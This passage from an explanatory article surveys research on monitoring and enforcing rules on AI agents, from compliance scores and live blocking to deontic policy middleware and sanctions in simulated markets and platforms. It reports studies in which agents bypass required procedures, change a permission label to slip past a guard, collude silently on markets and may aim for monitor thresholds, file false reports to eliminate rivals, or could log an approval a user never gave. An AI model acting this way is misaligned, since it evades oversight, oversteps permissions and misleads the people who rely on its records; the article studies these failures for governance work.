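The recorded agent broke none of them and scored 1. If it had used D before B, it would have broken one rule, with a weight of 4, and scored 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. If it had worked out the sum without using D, it would have broken the last rule and both rules about order, which require D to come after other calls. Its score would then have been 1 − 9/17, or about 0.47.

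The logic does not determine the weights, so setting them is a policy decision. Elkoussy and Perez gave most of the weight to the order and number of calls, and little to exact arguments, so that one early slip in arithmetic would not ruin the score. A hospital might prefer to put nearly all the weight on a single safety check. With equal weights, an agent that skipped this check but kept 39 minor rules would score 0.975. AgentLTL also lists the result for each rule, and that list is a better place to start looking for violations than the score.

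The sample rules also have a gap, because "Use B before D" compares only the first use of each tool. An agent that processed one number, added up the results, and then processed the other two would score a perfect 1, even though its total left out two numbers. The main benchmark would catch this error because it also requires the complete sequence in order.

Rules that begin with "for every" can pass because there is nothing to check. In a separate experiment, agents had to find where a function was defined in a software project, and a rule required every name in the answer to appear in a file the agent had read. The answer "I don't know" passes because it contains no names. When the instructions required evidence or a refusal, the large model Qwen3.5-397B passed slightly more often, but 92% of its passing answers were refusals. It was correct to pass these answers, since refusing broke no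 rule, but a high pass rate would be a poor measure of how well the agent had investigated.

### Seven models, with and without blocking

The main benchmark has twelve task templates involving loops, branches and lists, at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple arithmetic and have meaningless names, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings:

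- **No blocking.** The agent finishes, and the checker scores the run afterwards.
- **Block and warn.** The checker refuses a call that breaks a rule and explains why. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
- **Block, then stop.** The checker refuses the call, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Each cell gives the average compliance score and the percentage of correct final answers.

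| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | Block, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 33% | 0.72 / 30% | 0.62 / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 51% | 0.96 / 91% | 0.88 / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43% | 0.83 / 40% | 0.80 / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 56% | 0.87 / 79% | 0.53 / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 99% | 0.90 / 84% | 0.94 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94% | 0.82 / 71% | 0.74 / 64% |
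| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 83% | 0.89 / 77% | 0.72 / 60% |
| **Average** | **0.76 / 65%** | **0.85 / 67%** | **0.75 / 52%** |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez also report that warnings raised accuracy by about two points on average, but only because two models improved greatly. The other five gave fewer correct answers than before. Stopping the run produced the lowest accuracy for five models and the lowest compliance for three (four, according to the paper's text).

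Blocking probably lowered accuracy by preventing models from reaching the answer without following the prescribed sequence. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but followed the complete sequence in only 15% of cases, so it was evidently reaching the answer in other ways. When blocking prevented this, it didn't always reach the right answer. Blocking therefore did harm if only the answer matters, but if the order is itself a duty, as when a clinic's assistant must check for drug interactions before recommending a medicine, many of the original runs violated that duty despite ending with the right answer.

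The warnings may also have had an unfair advantage. The researchers generated each task's rules from its correct solution, so the agent could learn something about the right next step from a refusal. A company writing rules in advance would not have the solution to every task.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping a run can cause damage. If the checker ends the run after the agent has issued a refund but before it has closed the order, the shop's records will be inconsistent. Their arithmetic tools had no such side effects, so the experiment doesn't measure this damage.

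#### Training on the score

Because the score gives credit for partial compliance, it can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks, then tested it on new ones:

| Test | Compliance, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two task patterns absent from training | 0.63 → 0.80 | 8% → 46% |
| Familiar patterns, unfamiliar tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23% → 62% |
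| Main benchmark | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13% → 57% |

The average run on the main benchmark also shrank from about 50 calls to 9. The gains on new patterns and new tool names suggest that the model learned something about following procedures, beyond memorising particular sequences. It is less clear how much the compliance score contributed, since it made up only half of the reward. The other half was split equally between correct answers and similarity to the ideal sequence of calls.

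Performance fell sharply on one pattern, tasks with two nested loops, from six correct answers out of seven before training to one after. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model produced short runs that satisfied the rules without carrying out the inner loop, while the trained model attempted the loop and failed. That could explain the fall in compliance, but it doesn't explain how the untrained model got six answers right.

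### Checks during generation, and duties with conditions

In most of these tests, the checker reads a call after the model has written it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check calls while the model is generating them. Their system, Agent-C, has rules of the form "before X, Y" and "after X, Y". When a model proposes a call, a solver tests whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the system discards the call and has the model generate another.

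Agent-C can also consult the database behind the tools. One rule for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and to open only orders which that customer placed. The tool calls alone may not show who placed an order, so a checker limited to the trace could miss an agent opening one customer's order for someone else.

On the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, agents with Agent-C followed the encoded rules in 100% of runs. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 followed them in over 90% of retail runs but only about 70% of airline runs. Compliance is perfect because Agent-C lets through only calls that fit the rules, so this result can't reveal errors in the rules. More surprisingly, the share of tasks completed was also 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher with Agent-C.

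Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` for rules that require the user's consent. The tool only records the approval in the trace, which supplies the event missing from the AgentDojo logs. But the agent makes the call, so it could record an approval that the user never gave. An entry made by the user's own click would be better evidence.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) adds a way to avoid blaming an agent for others' failures. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For refunds, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent stays within the authorised amount. If the service sends invalid data, the checker reports a failed assumption and no violation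 by the agent. A contract of this kind could have distinguished a careless repair shop from one whose supplier was at fault.

If a refund requires a later confirmation message, the ContrAgent system keeps the contract active while the message is outstanding. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any open duties, and those still unmet after the reminder count as violations. The same checker works live and on recorded logs.

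In a live test on customer service procedures, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly refused from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests fell from 91% to 90%. With the procedure in the agent's instructions instead, the agent refused 94% of forbidden requests, but its success on permitted ones fell to 64%. The same contracts detected only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models. Correcting the most influential fact in the logs hardly changed that rate, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to gaps in the contracts.

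They also replayed runs from a successor to τ-bench, which normally judges an agent by the final state of the database. Claude 3.7, an older model, completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When runs also had to be free of violations, the figure was zero in all three domains. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59%, 26% and 19%. In the first domain, almost every violation that disqualified an otherwise successful task was therefore a breach of etiquette. A simple count of violations would have given these breaches the same weight as a refund to the wrong person.

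## Company rules for AI agents: permissions, duties and delegation

A company rule can require something before an AI agent acts, such as approval for every deletion. Many rules also require something afterwards. For example, a company might let an agent install software on its servers on condition that the agent then tells the chief information security officer. Refusing tool calls can't enforce this duty to report, because it begins only after the software is installed.

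Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present AgenticRei, a prototype that handles both halves. It runs as middleware, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, and deals with each action in three steps:

1. The middleware intercepts the tool call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "deployment agent, install software, server web-12".
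2. A policy engine looks for matching rules and returns "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule covers the action, "default deny".
3. The middleware either lets the call through or sends the agent a message about the policy it would have broken.

The agent's language model has no part in the verdict. If the engine crashes or takes too long, the verdict is also "default deny". Messages between agents go through the same steps.

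### Telling the security officer

Companies would write their rules in Rei, a policy language that three of the paper's four authors introduced in 2003. In simplified notation, the rule on installing software reads:

```
Permission: install software
    who:        any agent
    condition:  the server is one that the company manages
    provision:  notify the security officer
```

The last line creates the duty. When the engine permits an installation, a component called the obligation manager registers a duty to notify the security officer by a deadline. The middleware then adds the text of the duty to the tool result that the agent receives. Each permitted installation therefore produces its own normative token.

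Suppose the agent installs a program on web-12 at 14:00 and the company allows an hour for the notice.

| What happens | The duty | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the notice at 14:20 | Begins at 14:00, discharged at 14:20 | No |
| Agent has sent nothing by 15:00 | Begins at 14:00, escalated at 15:00 | Yes |
| Web-12 is a test server with a waiver | Waived | No |
| The company doesn't manage web-12 | Never arises, because the engine denies the installation | No |

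Escalation means that the manager runs a program the company has chosen, such as one that alerts a supervisor. The waiver in the third row was added to the original example and is modelled on one that Joshi and colleagues give for bank payments. Rei's term for such a waiver is "dispensation". It removes the duty itself, so the agent has nothing to violate. In the speeding taxi example, the institution waived only the fine, so the violation stayed on record.

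AgenticRei uses regimentation for bans, which works even if planted text has tricked the agent into attempting a forbidden call. The violations left to detect are unmet duties. The middleware has much less control over these, because the agent has to read the reminder in the tool's result and act on it, and the same planted text could lead it to ignore the reminder. Joshi and colleagues accept this limitation, and their system always registers the duty but relies on deadlines and later audits to check whether the agent fulfilled it.

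The printed rule leaves out the deadline. In the bank example, the 15-day limit appears only in a comment, which the engine can't reason about. If the real deadline is in the obligation manager's settings, someone could extend it from an hour to a month without changing the policy. The duty also follows from the permission to install, not from a successful installation, so the agent must notify the security officer even if the installation fails because the disk is full.

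Deciding what counts as a notice is harder. If the agent's own report is enough, AgenticRei has the same weakness as the repair contract, under which Heathhedge could report its own repairs. Joshi and colleagues propose that the security officer's system issue a signed certificate when a notice arrives, and that the company store it with the duty. One query could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and proof. They are still working on this part.

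### What an older standard already does

Joshi and colleagues argue that existing policy engines cover only permissions and prohibitions. They name XACML, an access-control standard, and two newer policy languages, Rego and Cedar. This is wrong about XACML. Version 3.0 of the standard, from OASIS, lets a policy attach obligations to a decision, which are actions that the enforcement software guarding the resource must carry out. Later in their paper, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge XACML's obligations and make the narrower complaint that the standard doesn't track an obligation through its lifecycle.

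The narrower complaint holds up. The two designs would treat the notice to the security officer quite differently:

| | XACML 3.0 | AgenticRei |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the notice | The enforcement software | The agent |
| When | Before the installation | After it, by a deadline |
| If nobody can send it | No installation | The installation stands, and the duty is escalated |
| How to make an exception | A separate rule without the obligation | A waiver that overrides the duty |

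The order in the first column comes from the standard's process model, in which the enforcement software fulfils the obligations and then opens access. If it can't interpret or fulfil an obligation, it must refuse access. For a simple notice, this is stricter than AgenticRei, since no program gets installed without the security officer being notified. But if the notice has to go by email and the mail server is down, the agent can't install the patch that would repair the server.

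XACML's approach also fails when a duty can't be carried out immediately. A bank can't report a payment before making it, so the enforcement software can at most commit to sending the report later, and the engine that made the decision gets no confirmation that it was sent. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), a discussion on an OASIS mailing list, Andrea Margheri, who was writing a thesis on the standard, asked what should happen when the enforcement software fails to carry out an obligation. One reply pointed out that the decision engine can't detect the failure.

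Another message in *XACML 3.0 Obligations* left it to the policy writer to define what an obligation means. An obligation to send an email could require that the email only be queued, that it be sent, or that a signed acknowledgement come back. The standard doesn't define the actions that obligations refer to, so the policy writer and the builder of the enforcement software have to agree on them privately. Fourteen years later, AgenticRei still doesn't settle what counts as fulfilling an obligation.

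Duties in XACML are instructions to software, with no record of who owes them, when they are due or whether they are still open. AgenticRei tracks the deadline, which is an advance, though a smaller one than the AgenticRei paper claims.

### When two rules apply

Large companies have many sources of rules, and these sometimes conflict. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, an organisation forbids agents to export regulated datasets, but lets an agent do so if it presents a credential from the compliance authority. Both rules apply to an agent with that credential. A third statement gives the permission priority over the ban, so the engine permits the export. The engine refuses an agent that has no credential, or has one from an issuer that the policy doesn't name.

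Joshi and colleagues say that engines that work through a flat list of rules cannot express this policy, but XACML can produce the same decisions. An XACML policy can put the permission first and have the engine use the first rule that applies, or it can let any permission override any ban. It can also specify which issuer an attribute must come from, and users can define their own methods for combining rules.

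Rei's advantage is that the priority statement lets only one specific permission override one specific ban. Suppose the company also has a general permission for analysts to export files. If any permission could override any ban, an analyst could export regulated data without approval. In Rei, the ban would still apply to the analyst. The statement also has a name, so an auditor can find it and the company can control who may change it. According to Joshi and colleagues, a ban always overrides a permission in Cedar, so a company using it would have to write the exception into the ban itself, as the university program does for suspended students.

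#### Bans on whole classes of data

In AgenticRei, a hospital can write one rule that bans agents from reading anything in the class "protected health information", instead of listing every type of record that qualifies. A separate file, called an ontology, specifies which types belong to the class. If the hospital starts to store genetic test results, someone adds them to the ontology and the ban then covers them.

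Joshi and colleagues contrast this with listing types by hand, where a type that nobody thought of is "silently unprotected". That overstates the danger, because an engine that denies by default would refuse to open a record of unknown type unless a broader permission covered it, such as one to read all hospital documents. Where such a permission exists, AgenticRei also leaves genetic tests unprotected if nobody adds them to the ontology. Its practical benefit is that the hospital has to update one file instead of every rule that mentions health data.

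#### A policy that blocks small payments

The longest example combines all of these features. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment unless the treasury has approved it. Payments above a legal threshold also create a duty to file a report with FinCEN, the US agency that collects such reports, unless the other party is exempt.

The printed rules contain two mistakes that Joshi and colleagues don't mention. The policy contains only one permission, for payments with treasury approval. Since the engine denies whatever no rule permits, the agent can't pay a $20 invoice without asking the treasury. If the treasury approves the invoice, the agent must also file a report, because the rule doesn't refer to the reporting threshold. A second permission for ordinary payments and a condition on the amount would fix both mistakes. Even specialists made these mistakes, in rules that fit on one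 page and can be checked by hand. A real company would have far more rules. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks tools for finding conflicts before a policy goes live, and that few teams have someone who understands both governance and formal logic.

#### What the prototype does so far

Speed seems unlikely to be an obstacle. On a single machine, the engine checked the bans and permissions for an action and looked up any duties in under 10 milliseconds. Its database took less than one millisecond of that, and passing the request back and forth took the rest. Joshi and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. They don't report how many rules the engine held or how many agents used it at once.

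The prototype only simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with the names in the policy. It doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name would pass. Connections to the software that companies use to run agents are also unfinished. The paper's evidence consists of worked examples, with no test on recorded agent runs like those Kekatos and colleagues replayed, so there are no figures for missed violations or false alarms.

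### Handing a duty to another agent

In AgenticRei's examples, a duty stays with the agent whose action created it. But people in organisations often pass duties on, and AI agents that divide up work will do the same. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) takes its account of delegation from the enterprise language, an ISO standard for describing organisations and their computer systems. The current edition, *Information technology — Open distributed processing — Reference model — Enterprise language* (ISO/IEC, 2015), predates today's AI agents. It was meant to make clear who is accountable when services from several organisations work together.

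The standard turns duties, permissions and bans into deontic tokens, which are records that someone can hold. A burden is a duty, a permit is a permission and an embargo is a ban. Milosevic and Rabhi use them in a design for a system that matches patients with clinical trials:

| Token | Holder |
|---|---|
| Permit to assess whether a patient is eligible | Matching agent |
| Burden of explaining its recommendation | Matching agent |
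| Burden of deciding whether to enrol the patient | Physician |
| Embargo on making that decision | All AI agents |

A physician who goes off shift can pass the enrolment burden to a colleague. If the burden passed to the matching agent instead, that agent would have to either break the embargo by deciding or neglect the burden by not deciding. The software that manages the tokens should therefore reject the transfer.

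*Enterprise Design, Operations and Computing with AI Agents* (Milosevic and Dejanović, 2024) explains that the holder of a burden must try to discharge it, either by doing what it requires or by engaging someone else to take it over. An action that moves a token, such as a burden, from one holder to another is called a speech act because, like a promise, it changes who owes what.

#### Nobody tells the security officer

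Suppose the agent that installed the program on web-12 (the installer) receives a burden at 14:00 to notify the security officer by 15:00. At 14:10 it delegates the job to a second agent (the messenger), which never sends the notice. Who is in violation at 15:00?

Linington, Milosevic and colleagues (2025), in *Using DSLs to manage consistency in long-lived enterprise language specifications*, describe two ways to delegate. An agent can pass on the token it holds, or it can create a fresh one for the other agent. They leave the choice to the designer, but it changes the verdict:

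| What the installer does at 14:10 | Who holds a burden at 15:00 | In violation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes its own burden to the messenger | Messenger | Messenger |
| Keeps its burden and creates a new one for the messenger | Both | Both |
| Tries to pass its burden, but the transfer fails | Installer | Installer |

Even the first row is open to argument. Under Milosevic and Dejanović's wording, the second agent must both take over the burden and do what it requires. On a strict reading, the installer has not discharged its duty until the messenger sends the notice, so both would be in violation. A company should decide which reading applies before an incident, because the token store alone will identify only the messenger.

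Being in violation is also different from being accountable. Under the standard, whoever delegates a task remains responsible for what the delegate does. The chain of delegations leads back to a party, meaning a person or organisation with legal rights and duties. In all three rows that party is the company, which can't escape a fine by blaming its messenger. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* takes the same view of authority, that an automated system can exercise only the authority that someone entitled to it has granted.

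A transfer at 14:59 would be more troubling. The messenger would hold the burden at the deadline and would be in violation, even though the installer caused the entire delay and no agent could have sent the notice in time. To discover this, an investigator would need a record of every transfer and its time, not just of the current holder. The investigator could then treat the two agents as the engine maker treated the service site and its late supplier.

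#### Who keeps the tokens

Milosevic and Dejanović conclude that agents can carry their own permits, but that burdens and embargoes belong in a central store where others can look them up. They compare a permit to a football ticket, which its owner will keep safe and show at the gate, and a burden to a traffic ticket, which its owner would be glad to lose. The store would also protect against the failed transfer in the third row, provided that it lists the installer as the burden's holder until the messenger has it. Otherwise, a lost message could leave the burden with no holder.

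A permit can remain in force after the reason for it is gone. In Milosevic and Dejanović's health example, a patient's consent to the use of their data gives the clinician a permit to read it. The clinician can delegate this permit to a program that recommends treatments, if the patient has agreed to sharing with third parties. The patient may withdraw consent at any time, but the printed code only announces the withdrawal and does not cancel the permits that depend on the consent.

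Milosevic and Rabhi's safety property has a similar gap. It requires that for every permit to access a patient's data, someone has discharged the burden of obtaining consent. If the patient consents on Monday and withdraws consent on Tuesday, the burden still counts as discharged on Wednesday, so a permit left in place satisfies the formula. They call this and three other properties provable, but give only the formulas without proving them.

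### Which version of the policy applied

A company may change its rules for agents every week, so anyone investigating an old incident needs to know which rules were in force. AgenticRei writes an audit record for each decision, containing the rule that matched, the issuers of any credentials, how long the decision took, and a hash of the policy files. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code.

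Suppose the installer puts its program on web-12 on 3 June at 14:00 and never notifies anyone. At 14:30 the company adopts a new policy that doesn't require a notice. In December, an investigator finds the policy hash in the audit record and compares it with the hashes of the company's archived policies. It matches the old version's hash, so the norm was valid when the agent acted, and the company can't claim that the duty never existed.

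A hash from 14:00 doesn't show whether the duty still held at 15:00. The university faced the same question when it repealed its registration rule in the middle of a semester. To answer it, the company would also need the date on which each version took effect and a stated policy on duties that are still open.

Using the hash well takes some care:

- It can't be turned back into the policy, so the company has to archive every version.
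- It identifies the files that the engine had loaded, which may not be the ones that management had approved. Comparing the hash with a register of approved versions would expose an outdated file.
- It changes if someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, so two different hashes don't prove that the rules were different.
- It has to cover the ontology as well as the rules, because adding genetic tests to a class changes what the agents may read.

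The audit record lists the names of the attributes the engine read but not their values, which protects private data but leaves investigators without some of the facts behind a decision. Joshi and colleagues note that repeating a decision exactly would require storing the full request. They also describe the log as append-only but not tamper-evident, so an administrator who managed to alter an entry might leave no sign of it.

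#### Limits on changing the rules

Version records help counter what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep. A company starts with a cautious pilot in which a person confirms every payment. It then gradually raises the limit for unconfirmed payments, until the agent moves large sums under rules meant for a trial. If the limit is part of the policy, each increase produces a new version with a new hash, and someone can ask who approved it.

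The enterprise language also restricts which changes are possible. In this standard, according to Linington and colleagues, a "policy" is a part of the design that its designers expect to change. It has a set of bounds, called an envelope, and rules on who may change it and when. In their example of a financial system, an administrator may adjust how interest is calculated after a tax reform, but may not install code that pays part of the money into the administrator's own pension fund. For the notice to the security officer, the envelope might allow any deadline between fifteen minutes and a day. An attempt to set it to a month would then fail, whereas a version record would only show the change afterwards. Joshi and colleagues want a similar way for a department to extend head office's rules without overriding them, but they list it as an open problem.

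### Use in industry and official guidance

Most of the evidence that companies use deontic tokens concerns one vendor, XMPRO, which sells AI agents for mines, oil and gas installations and factories. According to Milosevic and Rabhi, its product includes "Rules of Engagement", a governance framework that uses tokens based on the enterprise language. They report that such deployments have brought measurable improvements, but give no measurements. Their source is a page on XMPRO's website by the company's Pieter van Schalkwyk, with whom Milosevic has written two earlier works on the subject. The page doesn't cover how many burdens the agents hold, how often they miss a deadline or what happens when they do.

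Milosevic and Dejanović connected their own token software to crewAI, a popular framework for building teams of agents. crewAI has no built-in support for tokens, so they gave its agents a tool for looking up and handling tokens. This is weaker than AgenticRei's middleware because it depends on the agents using the tool. Milosevic and Dejanović recommend that companies start by blocking actions in advance, since language models are unpredictable and unmet obligations are particularly hard to monitor.

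Large technology firms have also announced products that check an agent's actions outside the language model. Joshi and colleagues cite two from spring 2026, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a Cisco gateway, as signs of agreement about where to enforce rules. They do not report how many companies use these products or with what results.

In April 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on adopting AI agents. According to Joshi and colleagues, the agencies recommend checking the policy at every action instead of only when the agent starts, and keeping a durable record of what each agent did and on whose authority. AgenticRei's log would partly provide such a record, but it lists the issuers of credentials, not a full chain of delegation like the one from the company to the installer to the messenger.

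American bank regulators have been less specific. Their guidance on model risk, also from April 2026, excludes generative AI and AI agents in a footnote but still makes each bank responsible for governing the systems it excludes. A bank that lets an agent make payments must therefore decide for itself what the agent's record should contain.

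## Simulated markets and platforms: detection followed by penalties

When an agent misses a deadline, AgenticRei alerts a supervisor but does not penalize the agent. Two simulations add penalties. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) fines firms run by language models for dividing up a market. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) lets AI agents report one another, and a report can lead to permanent removal. These penalties give agents a reason to obey, but also to evade the monitor or use it against competitors.

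### A published graph of penalties

In the market experiment, two firms sell the same two products, A and B. Each round, they choose how many units of each to make, up to 100 in total, and a product's price falls as their combined output rises:

price = 100 − (combined output) / 2

Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and Firm 2's costs are reversed. The firms can't communicate, but each receives the history of quantities, prices and profits. They could still cooperate silently by each keeping to one product. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models quickly did this in the same kind of market.

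The central norm requires each firm to choose its quantities independently. Before the first round, the software publishes a manifest, a file that lists five states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Starts here, or returns after a penalty | None |
| Warning | The monitor finds evidence of coordination | Public notice |
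| Fined | The evidence persists | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
| Suspended | The evidence persists for a long streak | No production for several rounds |
| Credited | Recovers and spends a credit | Brief stage before returning to active |

A program called the Oracle looks for the evidence. (It is a monitor, unlike the oracles on blockchains, which only supply facts.) It has four signals:

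- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction;
- their outputs of a product stay nearly equal for several rounds;
- one firm dominates a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

The Oracle applies fixed thresholds to the quantities and doesn't use a language model. The market software supplies the quantities, so the firms don't need a trusted observer.

Suppose Firm 2 makes almost nothing but B for several rounds. The Oracle opens a case, and a second program, the Controller, moves Firm 2 from "active" to "warning". If the pattern continues, the Controller begins fining it. After two clean rounds in a row, Firm 2 gets a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level. The Controller logs every change of state that it makes or rejects, with the case, the states before and after, the timing and any sanction. Each entry also includes a hash of the manifest to identify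 the rules in force, as AgenticRei's policy hash does.

### Three regimes, 270 runs

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market under this graph with one that had no rules and one that had rules only in the prompt. The prompt prohibited collusion and market division and mentioned possible monitoring, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

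The outcome measure combines two numbers. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if they share it equally and 1 if one firm has it all. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean, which is 0 if it makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one product. Both are then compared with a benchmark, the quantities at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own output alone:

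excess = (observed − benchmark) / benchmark

The two excesses place each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A concentration excess above 0.80 or a specialisation excess above 1.50 is enough for tier 4.

| | No rules | Rules in prompt | Graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
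| Concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Specialisation excess (higher firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The graph lowered the average tier for all six pairings. Rules in the prompt made little difference overall, though the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms were GPT-5 Mini.

The threat of a penalty rarely deterred firms by itself. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Some of the improvement may also have come from feedback rather than fines. Firms under the graph received a notice each round with their current status and advice to diversify across products. No group received these notices without the fines, so the two effects cannot be separated.

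Written rules don't fail in every task. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave an AI planner a confidential file that it could pass to a specialist in its own company or, with approval, to a better one outside. The planner broke the rule in 46 of 384 runs when it hadn't been told the rule, in 27 when given a brief version and in none when given a detailed one. A software guard allowed 22 violations because it relied on a permission label that the planner could change. A guard that checked the original permission blocked attempts in 51 runs and let none through.

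Obeying was easier there than in the market. The rule concerned one recognisable act, and the approved route earned 9 points, one fewer than the forbidden route. The market prompt contained a ban on a pattern that develops over many rounds, along with an instruction for each firm to maximise its profit.

### Does the trigger detect collusion?

None of the Oracle's signals involves prices, although higher prices are the main reason for prohibiting collusion. Specialisation also has an innocent explanation in this market, since each firm makes one product more cheaply than its rival. Applying the published formulas to some possible outputs shows how far the tiers and the prices can diverge:

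| Each firm's output (cheaper + dearer product) | Price of both products | Joint profit per round | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 + 26.7 (benchmark) | $63.33 | $2,889 | 0 |
| 60 + 0 | $70.00 | $3,600 | 4 |
| 80 + 5 | $57.50 | $2,875 | 4 |
| 100 + 0 | $50.00 | $2,000 | 4 |
| 30 + 30 | $70.00 | $3,000 | 0 |

Making 60 units of one product and none of the other is collusion in the usual sense, because customers pay more and both firms profit. But firms that make 80 and 5 units, roughly where Lin and colleagues' agents often settled, are still placed in the most severe tier even though they charge less than the benchmark price. In the last row, the firms charge the full monopoly price and split both products equally, yet the measure shows no evidence of collusion. The Oracle might open a case over this, since nearly equal outputs over time are one of its signals, but the run would still count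 as a success in the experiment.

The trigger and the outcome measure also use the same two numbers, so a firm that spreads its output to avoid fines automatically improves its tier, whatever happens to prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. One of their conditions for recovery is a concentration of at most 0.65, and the average under the graph works out to about 0.63. This suggests that firms may have been aiming for the limit, but the runs varied too much to show it.

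The published profits don't settle the question. The paper gives a "profit excess" of 26.6 without rules and 22.1 under the graph. These figures match the profit from an entire run divided by the benchmark profit for a single round, minus 1. By that formula, two firms that played the benchmark for 28 rounds would score 27. Without rules, pairs earned an average of $79,829 per run. One printed notice dates from round 25, so at least one run lasted that long. If all runs were equally long, these pairs averaged at most $3,193 a round, 11% above the benchmark. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the average pair earned less than the benchmark.

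The experiment therefore shows that the graph reduced market division, but not that it saved customers money. A better test for collusion would be whether a firm gives up profit by limiting its output. When each firm makes 60 units of one product, Firm 1 could earn an extra $200 a round by also making 20 units of B, so its restraint needs explaining. When they make 80 and 5, Firm 1 could earn more by making less of A, which is hard to reconcile with collusion to restrict output.

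#### Why false alarms weaken a fine

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for sanctions to deter collusion. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, the condition is

*pS* ≥ Δπ

This leaves out firms that pay although they competed fairly. If *q* is the chance of sanctioning such a firm, competing saves it only the difference, and the condition becomes

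(*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δπ

In the market above, perfect division raises each firm's profit from $1,444 to $1,800 a round, a gain of $356. Assuming a sanction costs a firm a single fine of 35% of $1,800, or $630, it deters collusion only if a colluding firm is at least 56 percentage points more likely to be fined than an honest one. Fining every firm would not deter collusion, because honest firms would be just as likely to be fined.

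### When any report removes an agent

Ye and Steinhardt came close to this situation in their simplest design, where a single report from any agent removed its target. They tested it in three environments:

- **Product marketing.** Agents write advertisements and compete for simulated users' votes, under norms adapted from Meta's advertising rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims.
- **Chatbot competition.** Two agents answer the same request and users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
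- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake whose fish population can collapse. The norms, from a United Nations code for fisheries, require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

Half of the agents in each simulation were badly behaved. In the main version, their behavior was a side effect of training on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to advertising, chatbots or fish. Other versions used agents instructed to compete aggressively or to misuse the reporting system. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

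In marketing and chatbot competition, the badly trained agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the others, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as violators. This made *p* and *q* in the condition above nearly equal, so even permanent removal gave agents little reason to follow the norms. In their written reasoning, some agents explicitly linked a report to getting rid of a competitor, although their training did not involve reporting.

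The same agents mostly reported accurately in the fishing simulation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting was in the agents' own interest there, because a neighbour who takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone else, whereas an advertiser benefits from removing any rival. But agents instructed to win aggressively made false reports that removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

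The study used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which agents had actually violated a norm. Its judgments matched those of a more expensive model for 89% of agents in marketing, 81% in chatbot competition and 82% in fishing. In most of the mismatches, GPT-5 mini had missed a violation. In fishing, the more expensive model found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. Some of the removals and reports that the study counts as false may therefore have been justified, though this is less likely in marketing, where the more expensive model found violations by 83 of the 621 cleared agents.

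### Scoring the reporters

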